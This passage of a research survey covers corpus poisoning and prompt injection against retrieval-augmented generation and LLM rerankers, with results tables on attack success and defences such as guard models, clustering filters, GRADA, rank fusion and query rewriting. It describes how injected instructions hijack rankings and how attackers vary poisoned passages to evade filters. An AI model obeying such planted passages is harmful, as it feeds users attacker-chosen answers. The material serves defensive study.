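Yin, Wang and colleagues measured the effect by repeating and extending an earlier study of attacks on LLM rankers. They gave each model up to 4,096 pairs or groups of four passages, placed an instruction in a passage that the model had not ranked first, and counted the attack as a success if the model then ranked that passage first. The table covers the only type of instruction that they could compare across all three methods. The last two columns come from a fuller test, in which the models reranked BM25's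 top 100 by setwise ranking. The attacked figure is the average of four variants.

| Ranker | Pairwise success | Setwise success | Listwise success | nDCG@10, clean | nDCG@10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 8% | 84% | 38% | 0.718 | 0.256 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 95% | 96% | 97% | 0.716 | 0.244 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 71% | 91% | 99% | 0.720 | 0.173 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.729 | 0.144 |
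| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | – | – |
| Flan-T5-XL, 3 billion | 3% | 5% | – | 0.695 | 0.700 |

Larger models were generally easier to manipulate, perhaps because they follow instructions better. On clean data, every model with an nDCG@10 in the table scored well above BM25's 0.506. Under attack, all of them except Flan-T5-XL scored well below BM25, so an operator with an exposed collection would have been better off without them.

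The attacked nDCG@10 is a worst case because the attacker placed an instruction in every irrelevant passage among the 100 candidates, whereas a typical corpus-poisoning attack adds a handful of passages. The success rates are more relevant to the typical attack. If five poison passages in a shortlist each win nearly all their comparisons, they fill the top five places, and the language model that writes the answer receives no clean passages. None of the tests includes a model released in 2026, and newer models may resist such instructions better.

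The output of listwise rankers also depends on the order of passages in the prompt. In the product-search study, the reranker was more likely to place an attacked listing in its top three when the listing was tenth in the input than when it was sixth. The effect was reversed for the recommending model, which makes it hard to predict from one stage how an attack will do in the other.

### Proposed remedies

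Choosing a different model is the simplest protection against injected instructions. Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, was almost immune and scored only a few points below the best models in clean nDCG@10. However, it failed to produce usable output in listwise ranking, and the attack had not been adapted to it. Its resistance is also specific to instructions. Query stuffing put as many as 61% of random passages in the top five of monoT5-base, a cross-encoder from the same T5 family.

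Another option is to filter passages before reranking. Yin, Wang and colleagues tested three public guard models, which detect malicious prompts, on their product-search attacks. The two attacks that most often reached the recommendations got past all three guards almost every time. The researchers then fine-tuned the smallest guard on attacks against 104 queries, and it caught nearly all of the attacks on other queries. With one attacked document for every nine clean ones, 29% of the documents it flagged were clean. The shortlist of 50 with five poison passages has the same proportions, so the guard would remove about two of the 45 clean passages. Training and evaluation used the same seven attack methods, so the test doesn't show how well the guard would detect a new one.

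Tamber and Lin trained a classifier on ordinary added sentences. It missed fewer than 1% of them on MS MARCO but 9% on TREC-COVID, a collection of medical papers. A second classifier, trained on hateful sentences instead, missed about a quarter of the ordinary ones on MS MARCO. The first also flagged 1.2% of MS MARCO's clean passages, or about 106,000 of 8.8 million, which makes it a poor tool for cleaning a collection in advance. If it ran only on a shortlist of 50 passages, the same rate would flag fewer than one clean passage per query on average.

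Guards that detect instructions miss text that only praises a product or confidently states a falsehood. *SCI-Defense* (2026) addresses such praise by having a language model grade passages for persuasion aimed at a ranker. Adversarial training, as in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, strengthens the reranker itself, mostly against edits to existing documents.

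Some rerankers do not use a learned model to judge relevance. ProGRank penalises passages whose scores are unstable. GRADA, which Tran and colleagues give as their example of a reranking-stage defence, uses the relationships among the shortlisted passages.

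## Duplicates, diversity and agreement among the retrieved passages

A cross-encoder scores each passage against the query separately, so it cannot detect that five passages on the shortlist make the same claim in nearly the same words. Methods that compare the retrieved passages with each other can detect this, but they interpret it differently. Diversity rules treat similar passages as a warning sign because they assume that one attacker wrote them all to support the same answer, while agreement scoring treats them as a sign of reliability because it assumes that genuine passages describe the same facts and so resemble one another.

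In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how similar retrieved passages were to one another in 900 cases from three attacks and three collections. In 896 cases, the poison passages were on average closer to one another than to the genuine passages. The table converts the paper's average distances for PoisonedRAG into approximate cosines.

| Collection and trigger | Between poison passages | Between genuine passages | Between poison and genuine passages |
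|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, copied question | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA, copied question | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| MS MARCO, copied question | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions, optimised | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, optimised | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| MS MARCO, optimised | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The assumption behind diversity rules holds well for this attack, but the one behind agreement scoring is weaker. On MS MARCO, the poison passages were closer to the genuine passages than the genuine passages were to each other.

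### Exact and near duplicates

The simplest diversity rule deletes repeated texts. A system computes a hash, a short code derived from a text's exact characters, for every passage and keeps one passage per code. Zou and colleagues tested this filter against PoisonedRAG. It did not change the attack success rate on any of the three collections, for either copied or optimised triggers, and just as many poison passages reached the top five. A language model had written each false text separately, so no two were identical, and even a one-character difference changes the hash.

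Comparing vectors catches looser copies. Jiao and colleagues delete a passage if its cosine with a higher-ranked one is 0.98 or more. This threshold is too high to catch PoisonedRAG's passages, which have an average cosine of about 0.93 with each other. Lowering it enough to catch them would also delete some genuine passages that report the same fact.

### Maximal marginal relevance

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a rule from 1998 for reducing repetition in search results, penalises similarity without a fixed cutoff. It fills the top-k one passage at a time. Each time it picks the remaining passage p with the highest value of

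λ · s(q, p) − (1 − λ) · max sim(p, t)

The maximum runs over the passages t it has already picked, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between relevance and variety. Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary ranking.

Suppose the retriever returns five poison passages, with similarities to the query of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.86, and five genuine ones, with 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.74. Without MMR, the poison passages fill the top five. With λ = 0.5 and the average similarities between passages from the first row of the table above, the best score in each group at each pick is as follows.

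| Pick | Best poison passage | Best genuine passage | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.410 | poison |
| 2 | −0.020 | 0.040 | genuine |
| 3 | −0.020 | 0.015 | genuine |
| 4 | −0.020 | 0.005 | genuine |
| 5 | −0.020 | 0.000 | genuine |

MMR removes four of the five poison passages but always keeps one that ranks first, because it selects the highest-ranked passage before there is anything to compare it with. The poison hit rate therefore stays at 1.

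If a single poison passage has a similarity of 0.90 to the query, the top five is the same with or without MMR. At 0.73, MMR can even help the poison passage. It would otherwise rank sixth, behind all five genuine passages, but MMR moves it up to fifth because it is less similar to the four passages already picked than the last genuine passage is.

An attacker can also defeat the rule by varying the wording. If the five poison passages were only as similar to each other as genuine passages are, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, they would take all five places again. These numbers are invented and only illustrate how the rule behaves, because neither Jiao and colleagues nor the agreement studies below tested MMR against poisoning.

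### Deleting a suspicious cluster

GuardRAG, the defence that Jiao and colleagues propose, uses similarity between passages to delete a whole group rather than to thin it out.

1. Retrieve ten passages instead of five and delete near-duplicates.
2. Measure the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sort these distances, and set a threshold in the middle of the largest gap between them.
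3. Merge passages into clusters until the average distance between clusters exceeds the threshold.
4. Among clusters of at least three passages, delete the one with the highest suspicion score.

The suspicion score is the cosine between the query and the cluster's centroid, times log(cluster size + 1), divided by the average distance of the cluster's members from the centroid. Large, tight clusters close to the query score highest. If the computed threshold is above 0.70, the system skips this step, because clustering at that threshold would merge ordinary passages.

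For one HotpotQA question about a goalkeeper's award, five poison passages had distances of 0.32 to 0.36 to their nearest neighbours, while the other five passages had distances of 0.61 or more. With a threshold of 0.49, the poison passages formed one cluster, and GuardRAG deleted exactly those five.

With five poison passages per question, GuardRAG deleted 100% of the poison passages that copied the question on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 95% on MS MARCO. It also deleted 3% to 10% of the genuine passages. Jiao and colleagues do not report the poison hit rate. If the retriever returned all five poison passages for every MS MARCO question, the surviving 5% would leave at least one in the results for 5% to 25% of questions.

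Answer attack success on HotpotQA fell from 77% to 6% with the language model Llama-2-13B. In a test with three poison passages, retrieving ten passages instead of five barely changed the rate without the clustering (74% against 76%). Clustering five passages lowered it to 8%, and clustering ten lowered it to 3%. The extra passages mainly improved accuracy, which rose from 60% to 86%, because they replaced the deleted ones. Zou and colleagues had already found that retrieving more passages is not enough, since PoisonedRAG's answer attack success on HotpotQA was above 40% even with 50 passages.

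Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that GuardRAG weakens when the retriever returns only a few poison passages. Its minimum cluster size is three, so it deletes one or two poison passages only if they happen to cluster with genuine text. If three genuine passages resemble each other closely enough, it deletes those and leaves the poison in place. The published tests use three or five poison passages, so they do not cover this case.

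*TrustRAG* (2025), which splits the retrieved passages with k-means, has the same problem. The paper shows that a single poison passage scatters among the clean ones instead of forming a tight group, and that the filter can then discard clean passages. A second check on shared word sequences keeps some of the clean passages. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which introduced the fluency and similarity filter RAGuard, tested TrustRAG and found a high false-positive rate, though the paper was presenting a competing filter. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) also assumes that poison passages form tight groups, but it clusters the collection before retrieval and removes texts that lie too close to a cluster's centre.

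### Attackers who vary their passages

Jiao and colleagues ran two attacks designed to break up the poison cluster. In the first, they split the five passages into a group of three and a group of two with different content. GuardRAG still deleted 99% of them. It deletes at most one cluster per question, so it could have deleted at most 60% if the two groups had formed separate clusters. The attack evidently failed to separate them, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if an attacker succeeded.

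In the second, more informative attack, the attacker wrote 15 passages per question and used the defence's own output to choose the five that were least concentrated. GuardRAG deleted 72% of the chosen passages, and answer attack success was 23%, compared with 6% for the divided passages and 77% without a defence. The attack lost little retrieval success, with at least three poison passages in the top ten for 93% of questions.

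Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, designed an attack that varies its passages and uses no feedback from any defence. Each passage has a different style and line of support for the false answer, and one passage casts doubt on the evidence for the true answer. They compared it with earlier attacks against eight defences, including TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG but not GuardRAG. The attack's largest gains in answer attack success came against defences that cluster passages or look for conflicts between them. Varying the text also takes little effort, because a language model writes it.

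### Rewarding agreement: GRADA

Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, start from the other premise. An attacker makes a poison passage resemble the query, but has no need to make it resemble the genuine passages. In their data, genuine passages had an average similarity of 0.82 with one another, while poison passages had 0.35 with genuine ones. GRADA treats the M retrieved passages as nodes in a graph and gives the link between passages i and j the weight

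w_ij = max(0, sim(i, j) − α · [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)])

The subtracted term weakens links between passages that closely match the query. Zheng and colleagues set α to 0.4 and measure similarity with BM25, averaged over both directions. They also tested plain similarity without the subtraction. Each passage then gets a score by the method of PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed for web pages:

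score_i = (1 − d)/M + d · Σ_j (w_ij / Σ_k w_jk) · score_j

The sum over j covers the passages linked to i, the sum over k covers those linked to j, and d is 0.85, so each passage passes most of its score to the passages it resembles. The system repeats the calculation until the scores converge, then keeps the five highest-scoring passages of the ten.

In an example with one poison passage and nine genuine ones, the invented query similarities are 0.90 for the poison and 0.60 for each genuine passage. The link between the poison and a genuine passage has weight 0.35 − 0.4 · (0.90 + 0.60) = −0.25, which is set to zero. Links between genuine passages have weight 0.82 − 0.4 · (0.60 + 0.60) = 0.34. The poison therefore receives no score from the other passages and ends with 0.015, while each genuine passage ends with 0.100.

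The original experiments match this example because Zheng and colleagues added one poison passage per question. The table gives the poison hit rate at 5 under PoisonedRAG with copied questions.

| Collection | No defence | Cross-encoder (BGE) | GRADA, embedding similarity | GRADA, BM25 | GRADA, BM25 with query penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 99% | 100% | 55% | 25% | 13% |
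| MS MARCO | 98% | 98% | 69% | 34% | 19% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 98% | 84% | 64% | 19% |

The cross-encoder almost always kept the poisoned passages, while GRADA with the query penalty removed them for more than four in five questions. With GPT-3.5, the attack success rate on answers fell from 56% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 59% to 10% on HotpotQA. GRADA doesn't call a language model to filter passages, and it adds about 0.05 seconds per query.

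Zheng and colleagues justify the single-passage test by arguing that a clustering step could merge PoisonedRAG's similar passages into one. GRADA has no such step, and its scoring formula makes a second poison passage very useful to the attacker. If two poison passages have a similarity of 0.93, their link has weight 0.93 − 0.4 · 1.80 = 0.21. Each passes its score to the other, and both settle at 0.100, the same as the genuine passages. Because the formula divides by the total weight of a passage's links, two passages linked only to each other score as high as a group of eight.

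Real passages have less regular links, but measurements also show that extra poison is a problem. When half of the ten retrieved passages were poison, GRADA removed 38% of the poison, less than the 50% expected from picking five of the ten at random. Answer attack success was still 27% lower than without a defence, perhaps partly because reordering the passages changes how much weight the language model gives them. Answer attack success fell by 17% even when Zheng and colleagues reranked only five passages and kept them all.

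### Keeping the largest cluster: TRIS

*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three filters, only one of which compares passages with each other. That filter embeds the 50 retrieved passages with a second model, divides them into three clusters with k-means, and keeps the largest cluster. Of the other two, one deletes a passage if its opening words nearly repeat the query, and the other uses a language model to check each passage against the answer the model would give without any documents. The table shows answer attack success on Natural Questions.

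| Filters in use | Copied question | HotFlip trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| Largest cluster | 33% | 57% |
| Repeated query | 4% | about 71% |
| Largest cluster and repeated query | 3% | 53% |
| Largest cluster and language model check | 11% | 28% |

Most of the protection against copied questions comes from the query filter rather than the clustering. Attackers can get past the filter by simply rewording the copied question. After rewording, an average of 4.97 of the five poison passages still reached the top 50, which left the clustering to do nearly all the filtering. About half of the poison survived, and the clustering also deleted about a third of the genuine passages, so it separated the two only weakly. The defence reduced answer attack success from 45% to 32% on Natural Questions and from 77% to 44% on HotpotQA.

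Munir and colleagues expected clustering with the second embedding model to help, because the attacker optimises against the retriever. When they clustered with the retriever's own vectors instead, the result was the same within chance (33% against 32% on Natural Questions).

They also report that, in a test of only 25 questions, adding up to 20 poison passages per question left answer attack success at 4%. They conclude that adding more poison cannot defeat the defence as it would defeat a vote. The query filter probably explains this result, because it deletes copied questions however many there are. But keeping the largest cluster is a kind of vote, and poison passages can form that cluster without being a majority. If 30 genuine passages split evenly between two clusters, for example, 20 poison passages form the largest one.

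With only five passages retrieved, TRIS failed, and the answer attack success rate was 85% to 93%. Munir and colleagues attribute this to unreliable clustering of so few passages. Another likely cause is that poisoned passages filled all five places. When its filters delete every passage, TRIS passes the original passages to the language model.

Some poisoned passages get past the clustering because they resemble genuine text. In one HotpotQA case, a poisoned passage imitated the real Wikipedia passage and changed only the name that answered the question, so the clustering grouped it with the genuine passages. Munir and colleagues attribute most of the remaining successful attacks on HotpotQA to such imitation. A copy with one altered fact scores well on agreement because it resembles the genuine passages about as much as they resemble each other.

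### Questions with one source, and questions with many

Agreement scoring can demote a genuine passage for the same reason it demotes a lone poison passage. If only one of the ten retrieved passages answers the question and the rest cover something else, the useful one may have few links and fall out of the top five. HotpotQA questions are prone to this because the passages that together answer them may have little in common. The table shows the share of questions answered exactly right on clean collections, without a defence and with GRADA's query-penalty version.

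| Language model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64% → 50% | 59% → 62% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 61% → 51% | 59% → 62% | 65% → 65% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 57% → 43% | 50% → 55% | 55% → 57% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 60% → 32% | 67% → 55% | 54% → 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 46% → 30% | 51% → 45% | 51% → 49% |

Zheng and colleagues report a 14-point loss on HotpotQA for GPT-3.5, but the larger Llama model lost 28 points there and 12 on Natural Questions. The loss on MS MARCO was small for every model. The version that uses embedding similarity lost at most four points with GPT-3.5, but it left poisoned passages in place for 84% of HotpotQA questions.

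GuardRAG can lose accuracy when a clean collection contains many paraphrases of correct passages. When Jiao and colleagues added near-identical copies of correct passages to a clean collection, accuracy stayed at 90% because GuardRAG deleted the copies and kept one of each. When they added paraphrases instead, no pair was similar enough to count as a duplicate, but the paraphrases formed tight clusters. GuardRAG deleted an average of 3.6 passages per question, and accuracy fell to 72%.

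The same thing happened during an attack in one Natural Questions case. The question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. The retriever returned five poison passages, four genuine ones and a page of apartment listings. The largest gap between distances put the threshold at 0.697, just under the limit of 0.702, and all nine passages about the town's location merged into one cluster, which GuardRAG deleted. The language model still gave the right county, although only the apartment listings remained.

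## Combining keyword search with several embedding models

An operator can look for agreement between retrievers instead of between passages. If a poison passage ranks high only because of one model's embedding space, a retriever that scores text differently should rank it low, and combining the rankings can then push it out of the top-k. Many search systems already combine retrievers to improve ordinary results, but this works as a defence only if the attacker's text ranks low in at least one of them.

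### BM25 and rank fusion

BM25, the usual form of keyword search, scores a passage by the query words it contains. Rare words count more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a long passage scores lower than a short one with the same matches. BM25 has no gradient for an attack optimiser to follow, but an attacker can raise a passage's score just by adding the query's words to it.

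BM25 scores and vector similarities are on different scales, so a system can't simply add them. Reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only the ranks:

score(p) = Σ_r 1 / (60 + rank_r(p))

The sum runs over the retrievers r, and a passage missing from a retriever's list scores zero for that list. 60 is a common choice for the constant.

A poison passage that ranks first in the dense list and is missing from the keyword list scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A genuine passage that ranks 61st in both lists scores 2/121, or 0.0165, and ranks above it. A genuine passage that ranks 62nd in both lists ties with the poison passage. But the poison passage leaves the top ten only if at least ten passages score higher, so if the two lists have only four passages in common, it can still come fifth.

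The result reverses when the poison passage also contains the query's words. The table assumes that the poison ranks first in the dense list.

| Rank of the poison in the keyword list | Fused score | Rank a genuine passage needs in both lists to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.0164 | 61st or better |
| 40 | 0.0264 | 15th or better |
| 10 | 0.0307 | 5th or better |
| 1 | 0.0328 | no rank is enough |

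The formula also favours passages that rank fairly high in every list. A poison passage ranked 15th in both lists scores 0.0267, more than a genuine passage that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other. Fusion can therefore put a poison passage in the top ten even when neither retriever ranked it there.

Even optimised gibberish may match some keywords. Ben-Tov and Sharif show two passages optimised for a question about a film cowboy's horse, one against E5 and one against the fine-tuned Contriever. Both contain the cowboy's surname and the word "horse", presumably because those words also bring the passage's vector closer to the query's. In a small collection, such a passage would still appear in the keyword search results, although its many unrelated words lower its BM25 score.

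Other systems add the scores after rescaling them. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 for each query and computes

score = α · v + (1 − α) · b

where v is the vector similarity, b is the BM25 score and α is the weight on the vectors. A poison passage with v = 1 and b = 0 scores α. A genuine passage with v = 0.8 beats it if b is above 0.2 when α = 0.5, or above 0.47 when α = 0.7.

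Rescaling can hurt genuine passages on a dot-product retriever, where a long poison vector can produce an extreme score. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's example for the fine-tuned Contriever, the poison scores 4.29 and the best genuine passage 1.97. If the lowest score in the list is 1.0, the genuine passage's rescaled similarity is only 0.29. With a weight of α = 0.7 on similarity, its total is at most 0.51 even with the best keyword score in the list, while the poison scores at least 0.70. Rank fusion avoids this problem because it ignores the size of the gap between scores.

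### RAGuard's result for BM25

Kumar and colleagues, who trained a retriever against false rewrites of relevant passages, also tested BM25 without any defence on the same poisoned collections. On Natural Questions, no attacks on BM25 succeeded at 5%, 10% or 20% poison, and 1.1% (two of 190 queries) succeeded at 30%. Across the same four levels, 23 attacks on 431 queries succeeded against the dense retriever trained on clean data.

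This comparison overstates how well keyword search resists attacks. BM25 found the relevant passage in the top five for only 7% of queries, compared with about 26% for the dense retriever, and a retriever that misses most relevant passages will probably miss most rewrites of them too. If successful attacks fell in proportion to recall, BM25 would have let through about six, but it let through two.

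On NFCorpus, the medical collection, BM25 let through no attacks on 2,481 queries, while the dense retriever let through about 20. Low recall can't explain the difference, because both had a Recall@5 of about 2%. The way Kumar and colleagues wrote the poisoned passages may have helped BM25. Their rewrites keep most of the original keywords, so a false passage and the true one should get similar BM25 scores. But some rewrites only add false statements, which makes the passage longer, and BM25 gives longer passages lower scores.

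Kumar and colleagues treat the result as a limit of the attacks they tested and do not present BM25 as a defence. They expect an attacker facing a combined system to write poisoned passages that work against both retrievers.

### Query stuffing

Query stuffing already suits attacks on both keyword search and embedding models, since a passage containing a copy of the query matches it in words and in meaning. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added five stuffed passages for each query to two small collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents). Each passage consisted of the query and a text from a prompt-injection benchmark.

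One study combined BM25 with latent semantic analysis (LSA) using reciprocal rank fusion with a constant of 60. LSA is an older method that derives vectors from the words documents share, without a neural network. The study also tested BGE-small, a neural dense retriever, on its own.

| Collection and retriever | nDCG@10, clean | nDCG@10, poisoned | Poison hit rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 100% |
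| SciFact, LSA | 0.295 | 0.119 | 100% |
| SciFact, BM25 and LSA fused | 0.465 | 0.183 | 100% |
| SciFact, BGE-small | 0.713 | 0.271 | 100% |
| NFCorpus, BM25 | 0.308 | 0.181 | 87.6% |
| NFCorpus, LSA | 0.221 | 0.131 | 82.4% |
| NFCorpus, BM25 and LSA fused | 0.267 | 0.160 | 91.0% |
| NFCorpus, BGE-small | 0.345 | 0.205 | 98.8% |

Fusion gave no protection on SciFact. On NFCorpus, the combined system retrieved poisoned passages for more queries than either component did alone, which can happen when a passage ranks moderately well in both lists. With one stuffed passage per query instead of five, the fused hit rate was still 100% on SciFact and 88.9% on NFCorpus.

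Fusion also lowered ordinary search quality here. BM25 alone had a clean nDCG@10 of 0.662 on SciFact, and adding the much weaker LSA reduced it to 0.465. Combining BM25 with a good neural retriever would probably give better search results, but there is little reason to expect it to resist stuffing, because BM25 and BGE-small each put stuffed passages in the top ten for every SciFact query.

Sung and colleagues also tested attackers who know only some of the query's words. On the 162 SciFact queries with at least eight distinct content words, two randomly chosen words, on average a fifth of the query, gave a fused hit rate of 39.5%, and four gave 89.5%. These rates would probably be much lower on a large collection, because few of SciFact's 5,183 genuine documents contain the same two words, while thousands could in MS MARCO.

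Since a stuffed passage contains nearly all of the query's words, an operator could reject passages that match the query too well. Sung and colleagues tried this by measuring what share of the query's words each passage contains, giving rare words more weight. A threshold of 95% removed from the top ten every passage that contained the full query. They point out that the rule is specific to this attack and that overlap filters can sharply reduce ordinary search quality. The median NFCorpus query has only two content words, so a genuine passage can easily contain all of them.

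They also reranked the results with maximal marginal relevance, and the poison hit rate did not change.

### Attacks optimised for vectors, and for both

The combination looks much better in Thornton's results for optimised poison. His attack uses two documents, one that delivers the harmful instructions and another that links them to harmless subjects. He counts retrieval as successful when both reach the top five for the target query, and the table shows the share of attacks that met this condition. The hybrid column covers α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and FEVER is a collection of Wikipedia articles.

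| Collection | Documents | Attack optimised for | Attacks | Vectors alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Stack Exchange | 67,941 | vectors | 50 | 38% | 0% at every weight |
| Security Stack Exchange, sample | 2,000 | vectors and keywords | 25 | – | 20% to 44% |
| FEVER, sample | 2,000 | vectors | 25 | 100% | 100% at every weight |

On the full Security Stack Exchange collection, adding BM25 to vector search stopped all 50 attacks. The poison hit rate may still have been above zero, because one document of a pair could have reached the top five. With vector search alone, at least one document did so in 72% of attacks, nearly twice the rate at which both did.

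Thornton then added keywords to the poison in 25 different configurations, and none got both documents into the top five. Differences between the tests may explain the apparent conflict with the query-stuffing results. Thornton's documents run to 300 tokens or more, so a few extra keywords make up a small part of the text, and BM25 penalises length. The collection also contains many questions and answers about the same security subjects, so many genuine documents contain the same words.

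An attack that optimised similarity and keyword overlap together succeeded in 20% to 44% of trials. Thornton concludes that hybrid retrieval still makes attacks considerably harder, but his results don't establish this. The joint attack's best rate is higher than the 38% that the original attack achieved on vectors alone. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because he ran the joint attack against a sample of 2,000 documents and the original against all 67,941, and the smaller pool favours the joint attack. The 25 trials cover only five scenarios, each repeated five times.

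On FEVER, the same combination stopped none of the poison. Thornton reports 0% attack success there only because his definition of success also requires the poison to stay out of the results for harmless queries, and the FEVER poison appeared for more than 90% of those as well. For a defence that acts on ranking, this is worse than poison that appears only for the targeted queries.

The results probably differ between the two collections because general Wikipedia articles rarely discuss how to bypass a company's login system, so a poison document on that subject can be the best match in both words and meaning. Keyword search demotes poison only when genuine passages match the query's words better.

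Thornton recommends giving the vectors a weight of at most 0.5, but his results don't support choosing that over 0.7. All three weights he tested stopped every pair on one collection and none on the other.

### Ensembles of embedding models

An operator can also combine several dense retrievers, with or without BM25. Each model needs its own index of the collection and must encode every query. With three models and reciprocal rank fusion, a poison passage that ranks first for one model and is missing from the other two lists scores 1/61. A genuine passage beats it by ranking 122nd or better in all three lists, since 3/182 is just above 1/61. The protection therefore depends on whether poison made for one model fails on the others.

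Passages that older attacks optimise against one retriever usually fail against others. Li and colleagues used HotFlip to optimise passages against each of seven retrievers, added them to the Natural Questions collection, and searched it with each of the other six. Most hit rates at 20 were 0.0%, even with 50 passages, and results on MS MARCO were similar. They suspect that the attack depends too closely on the gradients of the model it was optimised on, and that the models represent the same tokens differently.

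Poisoned passages made with GASLITE, the stronger optimiser, transfer somewhat better between models. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested passages made for each of their nine retrievers on all the others. Transfer was generally limited but did occur between related models, namely the two versions of Contriever, the two versions of MPNet, and E5 and Arctic. Arctic's developers built it by training E5 further, though the names don't suggest a connection. An operator who combined E5 and Arctic as if they were independent would get much less protection than expected, so the models in an ensemble should be built from different base models.

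Transfer was weakest when the attack targeted queries on all subjects. Neither group optimised passages to work on several models at once. An attacker who has the weights of every model in an ensemble could do so by maximising the sum of the similarities, much as Thornton's joint attack added keyword overlap to vector similarity. Testing such an attack would show whether an ensemble is harder to poison or only requires a longer optimisation.

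Transfer between models is largely irrelevant when the poison does not depend on one model's weights. On the three newer models that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, query stuffing reached the top ten for 47% of queries on GTE-ModernBERT, 80% on Stella and 100% on Qwen3-Embedding. Fluent text can also transfer. *SilentRetrieval*, an attack also evaluated on hybrid retrieval, had an average hit rate at 10 of 64.7% on retrievers it was not optimised for.

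Rank fusion can place a stuffed passage above a genuine one that most of the models rank first. Suppose that the stuffed passage ranks 20th for each of three models, and that the genuine passage ranks first for two of them but is missing from the third list. Under reciprocal rank fusion with a constant of 60, the stuffed passage scores 3/80, or 0.0375, and the genuine one scores 2/61, or 0.0328, so the ensemble ranks the stuffed passage higher.

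## Rewriting the query before retrieval

In query rewriting, a language model paraphrases the user's question and the retriever searches with the paraphrase, in the hope that a poisoned passage fitted to one wording won't be retrieved for another. The operator doesn't have to change the retriever or the index, and attack papers routinely test their poisoned passages against this defence. *DenialRAG* (2026), which presents an attack that adds a single document, tests it as one of five defences and describes its purpose as reducing the direct word overlap between the query and the poisoned passage.

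Rewriting a query to overcome differences in wording helps keyword search more than dense retrieval. BM25 loses a match whenever a word changes. Training a dense retriever pulls the embeddings of different wordings of a question towards the passages that answer it, and so towards each other.

### How far a paraphrase moves the query

Suppose that all vectors have length one and that a paraphrase q′ has a cosine of c with the original query q. Then

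q′ = c · q + √(1 − c²) · u

where u is a direction at right angles to q. Writing p for a passage's vector, the score of the passage for the paraphrase is

q′ · p = c · (q · p) + √(1 − c²) · (u · p)

The first term shrinks every passage's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. Only the second term can reorder passages, and its weight is small when c is close to one.

In Ben-Tov and Sharif's E5 example, the poison passage has a cosine similarity of 0.976 with the query, and the best genuine passage has 0.905. The last column of the table shows how much higher the genuine passage's u · p must be than the poison's for it to rank first.

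| Cosine of paraphrase and original | First term, poison | First term, genuine | Lead in u · p needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.956 | 0.887 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.927 | 0.860 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.878 | 0.815 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.781 | 0.724 | 0.09 |

If u were a random direction in 768 dimensions, the genuine passage's u · p would typically be about 0.015, which is far too small in every row. The new wording has to move the query towards the genuine passage specifically, for instance by using that passage's technical term. To remove all poisoned passages from the top five, five genuine passages must benefit in this way. A loose paraphrase is more likely to work because it moves the query further, but it may slightly change the question.

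Rewriting the query weakens poisoned passages even less when they target the centre of a topic, because the attacker didn't fit them to any single wording. These passages already work on questions that weren't used to optimise them, and a paraphrase usually differs less from the original query than a new question on the same topic does.

An attacker who expects paraphrasing can apply the same objective to a single question by targeting the centroid of many paraphrases of it. If the paraphrases have an average pairwise cosine of 0.90, the square-root rule gives an ideal passage an average cosine of about 0.95 with them, still well above 0.905.

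### Tests with one paraphrase at a time

Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each target question. For each paraphrase, they retrieved the top five passages and had the language model answer the paraphrased question from them. The five poisoned passages were still the ones written for the original wording. In the table, "poison share" is the average share of the top five passages that are poisoned.

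| Collection and trigger | Answer attack success, original | Answer attack success, paraphrased | Poison share, original | Poison share, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, copied question | 97% | 87% | 96% | 83% |
| Natural Questions, optimised | 97% | 93% | 100% | 94% |
| HotpotQA, copied question | 99% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, optimised | 94% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
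| MS MARCO, copied question | 91% | 79% | 89% | 70% |
| MS MARCO, optimised | 90% | 81% | 94% | 80% |

The poison hit rate at 5 cannot be lower than the poison share, so it was at least 70% in every case and 100% on HotpotQA. Answer attack success fell by 4 to 12 points. On HotpotQA it fell by 6 and 8 points even though poisoned passages still filled the top five, so the gain there came from the language model, which also received the reworded question.

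Rewriting the query lowered the ranking of passages with optimised triggers less than that of passages with copied questions. Vector length may explain this, because the tests used Contriever with the dot product, which is sensitive to it. The false text after the trigger also limits what rewriting can achieve, because it often reaches the top five without any trigger.

Results for later attacks are similar. *Confundo* (2026) trains a model to write poisoned passages that remain effective in practical RAG systems. With Llama 3 8B as the answering model, paraphrasing the question lowered Confundo's answer attack success from 88% to 81%.

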